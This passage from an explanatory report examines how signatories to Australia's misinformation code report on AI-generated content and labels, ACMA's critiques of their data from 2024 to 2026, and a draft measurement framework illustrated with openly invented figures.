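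The companies publish Australian figures for misinformation in general. TikTok removed 28,511 videos under its misinformation policies in 2023 and 20,954 in 2024. YouTube removed about 20,000 videos uploaded from Australia in 2023 and 5,169 in 2024, but its figures also include spam and scams. Some of these videos were probably AI-generated, but the totals don't show how many. The fall in removals doesn't necessarily mean fewer deepfakes, since it could also reflect changes in policy, enforcement or the amount of spam.

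Apple, Redbubble and Twitch seem to have said little or nothing about AI-generated content. ACMA mentioned no measures against AI-generated content in the report cards it published on them in 2024, and DIGI did not mention the three companies in its 2025 summary. Apple described how it checks the quality of Apple News, Redbubble described screening for topics such as anti-vaccine propaganda, and Twitch described media literacy materials.

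This matters less for Apple News, which carries articles from publishers, than it would for an open social network. Redbubble sells products printed with its users' designs, and a fake photograph on a T-shirt is unlikely to fool many people. Twitch has the weakest excuse, since a streamer could use AI to imitate a politician's face or voice live, and the fake would reach viewers before anyone could check a file.

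### AI as a moderation tool

The signatories also use AI to find posts that break their rules, which is easy to confuse with measures against AI-generated content. DIGI listed "proactive AI tools" and labels for AI-generated content in the same sentence of its 2025 release. A moderation system might flag a false claim that a person wrote, and an AI label might go on a harmless cartoon.

Microsoft's 2023 report included Australian data on the effectiveness of its AI-enabled moderation and on the comments it had blocked on Microsoft Start, its news service. Redbubble reported how many accounts it had blocked or removed using abuse-detection software. During the Voice referendum, Meta used automated keyword detection to find posts containing phrases such as "double vote". That system can catch false voting advice written by a person or a chatbot, but a search of a post's text would miss a deepfake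 video that gave the same advice aloud.

TikTok says that, of the misinformation it removed in Australia in 2024, it found more than 95% before a user reported it. The rate does not cover videos that TikTok left up, including any deepfakes that neither its systems nor its users recognised.

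## Has ACMA found these measures adequate?

ACMA has credited the signatories with acting on AI-generated content, but it has not been able to tell whether their measures work. In its 2024 report, ACMA said the companies disclosed too little for anyone to determine whether their systems gave Australians adequate protection from misinformation. It was more positive about AI, both then and in 2025, but it was mostly assessing whether companies had introduced AI measures, which is much easier to show than whether those measures work.

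### The 2024 report

The September 2024 report assessed what the companies had said about their work in 2023. ACMA credited Google, Meta and TikTok with responding to its July 2023 advice by reporting on AI. Its examples were Google's "About this image" feature, YouTube's disclosure rule, and the new AI labels on TikTok and Meta's services. But Meta and TikTok had given no data on how the labels performed, such as how many AI-generated posts they missed or whether they made anyone more sceptical.

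ACMA had a similar complaint about warning labels on misinformation. Most of the companies' figures counted removals, and few covered posts that companies left up with a warning or showed to fewer people. ACMA suggested that companies publish data on how Australians engage with labelled posts. This data would be especially useful for AI-generated content because labels are the main measure for it, and platforms usually remove it only when it breaks another rule.

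ACMA counted Adobe's detailed description of its provenance projects as a strength. But Adobe had not explained what its 200 million assets with Content Credentials meant for combating misinformation. ACMA wanted examples of the credentials limiting the harm from a particular falsehood. Adobe also gave no Australian figures for three of its five commitments, including the two most relevant to Content Credentials (1a and 4). ACMA found it unclear why Adobe had not accepted outcome 5, on political advertising, since campaigns can make ads with Adobe's products.

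ACMA was more critical of the reporting in general. It called the data "patchy" and said Australians could not be confident that platforms were delivering on their commitments. Every signatory omitted Australian figures for at least three of its commitments. Some published figures also contradicted each other. Meta first reported removing 180,000 pieces of content from Australian accounts in 2021, then two years later described the same number as global.

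Platforms sometimes dropped useful detail from one year's report to the next. For 2022, TikTok divided the 15,702 videos it removed for misinformation into medical, dangerous and election categories, with 132 in the election category. Its 2023 report omitted this breakdown, so it didn't show whether election removals had risen or fallen. A separate count of AI-generated videos would have been just as informative.

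ACMA has complained most persistently about the lack of key performance indicators (KPIs), targets against which a company can judge its own measures. In 2024 it found "no discernible progress" towards them. DIGI's independent reviewer agreed, writing that improvements to the reporting regime had stalled.

Microsoft's figures show why targets matter. ACMA praised the company for reporting the same figures each year and explaining the changes. Its advertising business rejected 191 million ads in 2021 and 1.33 billion in 2023, an increase Microsoft linked partly to new policies across its network and possibly to expansion into new markets. Without a target, however, readers can't tell whether Microsoft got better at catching bad ads or just received more of them.

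### The measurement framework

ACMA responded to these problems with a draft measurement framework, which sets a common format for the companies' reports. The first version covers two of the code's objectives: protecting users from harm caused by misinformation, and protecting services from inauthentic behaviour.

Under the draft, companies would describe their policies and systems in a standard form and update the description only when something changed. They would also report a common set of figures each year, which might cover what action they took against misinformation, how effective it was, how far the misinformation spread, and how many complaints they received.

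Each company would then use the figures to set its own KPIs, because services differ too much to share a single target. In ACMA's example, one company aims to remove all prohibited misinformation within 48 hours, while another that prefers to label it or reduce its distribution aims to act within 24 hours.

ACMA hired Moonshot CVE, an outside firm, to test the draft framework. According to ACMA, Moonshot concluded that it was "essentially infeasible" for third parties to verify the companies' data or collect their own. The framework would therefore depend on companies reporting accurately. ACMA could have compelled them to keep and hand over the relevant records if Parliament had passed the 2024 misinformation bill.

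Moonshot's conclusion probably applies better to a complete audit than to narrower tests. *Functioning or Failing* summarises experimental research from 2023 and 2024 by Reset Tech Australia, the advocacy group whose complaint led to X's expulsion. The research found that platforms' moderation and ad approval systems had failed to reduce the risk of spreading misinformation. Researchers could test AI labels similarly by uploading harmless videos they had generated with AI and counting how many the platform labelled. They would learn how well the platform detected those videos, but not how many other AI-generated videos Australians were watching.

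### The framework applied to an AI label

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a video platform labels realistic AI-generated videos. It randomly samples 10,000 videos that Australians watched during the year, and its reviewers find that 500 of them are realistic and AI-generated. The label appears on 300 of these and on 30 genuine videos.

| Figure to report | Invented result | Why it matters |
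|---|---|---|
| AI-generated videos with the label | 300 of 500 (60%) | The other 40% went unlabelled |
| Labels on genuine videos | 30 of 330 (9%) | Wrong labels can discredit real footage |
| Views of AI-generated videos with the label showing | 700,000 of 2 million (35%) | A label that arrives late misses most of the audience |
| Viewers who believe a fake video is real | 40% without the label, 25% with it | The label should change what people believe |
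| Successful appeals by uploaders | 120 of 200 | Many successful appeals suggest careless labelling |

The label covers 60% of the videos but only 35% of the views. The platform could be labelling videos after they have spread, or missing the most popular ones. A reasonable KPI would be to raise the labelled share of views from 35% to 80% within a year.

To measure the label's effect on beliefs, the platform would have to show it to a randomly chosen half of viewers and ask all viewers whether the video was real. Comparing labelled videos with unlabelled ones wouldn't work, since the unlabelled ones might be more convincing. The platform should also ask about fakes it failed to label, because people who are used to seeing labels may trust an unlabelled video more.

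The total number of labels, which is the kind of figure TikTok has published, is of little use without the total number of AI-generated videos. If a platform labels 1 million of 1.25 million AI-generated videos one year and 2 million of 5 million the next, the number of labels doubles but the share of videos labelled falls from 80% to 40%.

The draft framework might not produce any of these numbers. ACMA did not intend it to collect information on specific harms, and the framework's common figures concern misinformation rather than AI-generated content in general. A company could adopt the whole framework and still publish nothing about its AI labels. ACMA would have to ask for separate figures on AI-generated content.

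### The 2025 report

ACMA was more positive about signatories' AI measures a year later. When it announced its fourth report in September 2025, it said that signatories were continuing to update their AI policies and adopt industry-wide standards for labels and provenance (ACMA, 2025). In its summary of the report, ACMA said they were "taking these threats seriously" and putting measures in place to reduce harm.

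The summary supports this by citing the Tech Accord on elections and the adoption of C2PA. These show that companies made an effort, but not that Australians saw fewer convincing fakes, because a company can sign an accord or join a standards body without its labels reaching many viewers.

ACMA also described a problem that labels don't address well. AI lets people produce misinformation and spam faster and at a larger scale, which lowers the overall quality of information and makes accurate material harder to find. Someone looking for flood warnings among hundreds of AI-generated posts would still struggle even if every one were labelled. This problem is close to the collective harm that Bailo and colleagues wanted the code to treat separately.

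On data, ACMA found that most signatories had made "modest improvements" in their Australian reporting. It counted the sets of figures in each company's report:

| Signatory | Datasets | Australian datasets | Australian datasets covering three or more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Apple | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Google | 60 | 45 | 0 |
| Meta | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 49 | 31 | 25 |
| Redbubble | 8 | 7 | 2 |
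| TikTok | 24 | 23 | 0 |
| Twitch | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 170 | 117 | 27 |

About 69% of the datasets were Australian, but only 27 of those covered three or more years, and 25 of the 27 were Microsoft's. To see a trend for other companies, ACMA or any other reader would have to combine data from older reports.

The counts cover every subject, so Google's 45 Australian datasets don't show that it reported well on AI. A year earlier, for example, 11 of its new Australian figures were about spending on political ads. Adobe's count of zero is more informative, because its work under the code centred on provenance, yet it provided no measure of the effect in Australia.

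ACMA also found that signatories were removing less misinformation in Australia. Meta's count fell from 91,000 items in 2022 to 9,700 in 2023 and 350 in 2024. ACMA had earlier concluded that Meta's removal figures appeared to cover only health misinformation. If that was still true in 2024, that year's count would not include a deepfake of a politician that Meta had removed. Some platforms attributed the changes in removals to better operations and moderation. This may be true, but the totals can't confirm it because they don't show how much misinformation remained.

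Fact-checking was declining too. *Big tech’s platform fact checking ‘stalling’ in Australia* (Brookes) reported that about 3 million fewer pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram carried a fact-checker's warning in Australia in 2024 than in 2023. More AI labels don't make up for this decline, because an AI label doesn't indicate whether a claim is true.

ACMA's survey that November suggests the companies' AI measures may have two gaps. Users of Instagram, X and TikTok were more likely than Facebook and YouTube users to see misinformation in their feeds. X no longer reports under the code. YouTube users were the most likely to see misinformation in advertisements. Google's AI disclosure rule for advertisers applies to election ads, so it would not cover an ad in which a fake doctor promotes a miracle cure, although Google's other advertising policies might prohibit such an ad.

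### The 2026 report

In its fifth report, ACMA again asked for better data. According to Telecompaper's *ACMA calls for more consistent reporting under Australian disinformation code*, ACMA said that most of the seven remaining signatories had provided a substantial proportion of Australian data, but it found continuing gaps in standardised metrics and in the comparability of the Australian figures.

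Companies began reporting on generative AI in their reports for 2023, so this was the first round in which they could have shown a three-year trend for AI labels. However, the AI finding that ACMA highlighted when it released the report was about moderation tools, not labels.

The signatories don't appear to have fully adopted the measurement framework, though some may use parts of it. In 2024, ACMA hoped they would use a first version in their next reports. When those reports arrived in 2025, ACMA found the information consistent with previous years and was still encouraging companies to provide clear KPIs. ACMA's complaint about standardised metrics in 2026 also suggests that the signatories had not adopted the framework's common figures.

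### What the companies report in Europe

Several signatories also report under the European Union's code on disinformation, which has a more demanding format in which companies describe their actions and provide figures on the effects of specific measures. The EU code also calls for industry-wide indicators of how much disinformation people encounter and where it comes from. The company TrustLab piloted these indicators on six platforms in Poland, Slovakia and Spain in 2023. The pilot was limited, partly because of data constraints, but it suggests that outsiders can collect some useful data.

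ACMA found that companies had published figures in Europe that they left out of their Australian reports for 2023. Google gave detailed data on views of content that broke its rules, and TikTok reported the effects of its measures against fake likes and followers. Meta published how often people who started to reshare a Facebook post with a fact-checking label decided not to finish.

None of ACMA's examples is about AI-generated content, so they don't show that Europeans get better data on AI labels. But Meta's reshare figure shows that a platform can measure how people respond to a label. Meta could calculate the same rate for posts with an "AI info" label in Australia and compare it with the rate for similar posts without one.

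The European Commission can also demand answers about AI under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It sent formal requests to Google, Meta, Microsoft's Bing, TikTok and others, asking how they were reducing the spread of deepfakes and the risk of false answers from generative AI. ACMA can only ask for voluntary replies on these subjects.

The EU has since tied its disinformation code more closely to this law. In March 2026, companies published their first reports since the code was recognised under the Act, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026).

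### The critics and the industry

Reset Tech Australia's *Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation Needs More Than Industry Drafted Codes* argues that the Australian code's problems go beyond missing figures, because the independent reviewer can check only claims that are publicly verifiable. If a platform reported that it labelled 90% of realistic AI-generated videos, the reviewer could confirm that the label existed but could not check the percentage.

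The group also argues that the complaints process discourages complaints because the public has no right to the data needed to prove a report wrong. Parliament of Australia's *Transparency, integrity and compliance measures for digital platform providers*, a chapter of the Senate committee's report on the 2024 bill, records that Reset Tech Australia made a similar case against the code's accountability mechanisms.

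Reset Tech Australia goes too far in saying that platforms can "freely mislead the public" in their reports. As the group points out, a report that complies with the code may still breach Australian consumer law on misleading conduct. Complaints can also have some effect, as when Meta clarified its report's description of its fact-checking program after the group complained. But outsiders could read that description for themselves, and a false figure about AI labels would be much harder to challenge.

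In June 2025, DIGI promised to consider ACMA's recommendations in its review of the code, but neither it nor the companies seem to have answered these criticisms of the AI data directly. DIGI's announcement also included a statement that efforts to make the provenance of AI-generated content more visible were "starting to bear fruit".

DIGI's next annual report said that platforms had blocked millions of fake accounts in 2025 and that no major foreign disinformation campaign had yet targeted Australia, according to MLex's *Big Tech platforms block 'millions of fake accounts' in Australia* (2026). DIGI also warned that AI was making threats more sophisticated. Blocking fake accounts can stop a deepfake from spreading, but the number of blocked accounts doesn't show how well platforms handle deepfakes that real users share.

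One major signatory said it did not publish figures from several years together because they would need contextual commentary. DIGI's reviewer rejected this reason because providing such commentary is a core purpose of the reports.

The companies could argue more convincingly that industry-wide metrics are hard to design for such different services, which ACMA accepts. They could also argue that publishing exactly which AI-generated videos they miss would help people evade detection. That would justify keeping the technical details private, but publishing a yearly figure for the share of AI-generated videos labelled in Australia would help those people very little.
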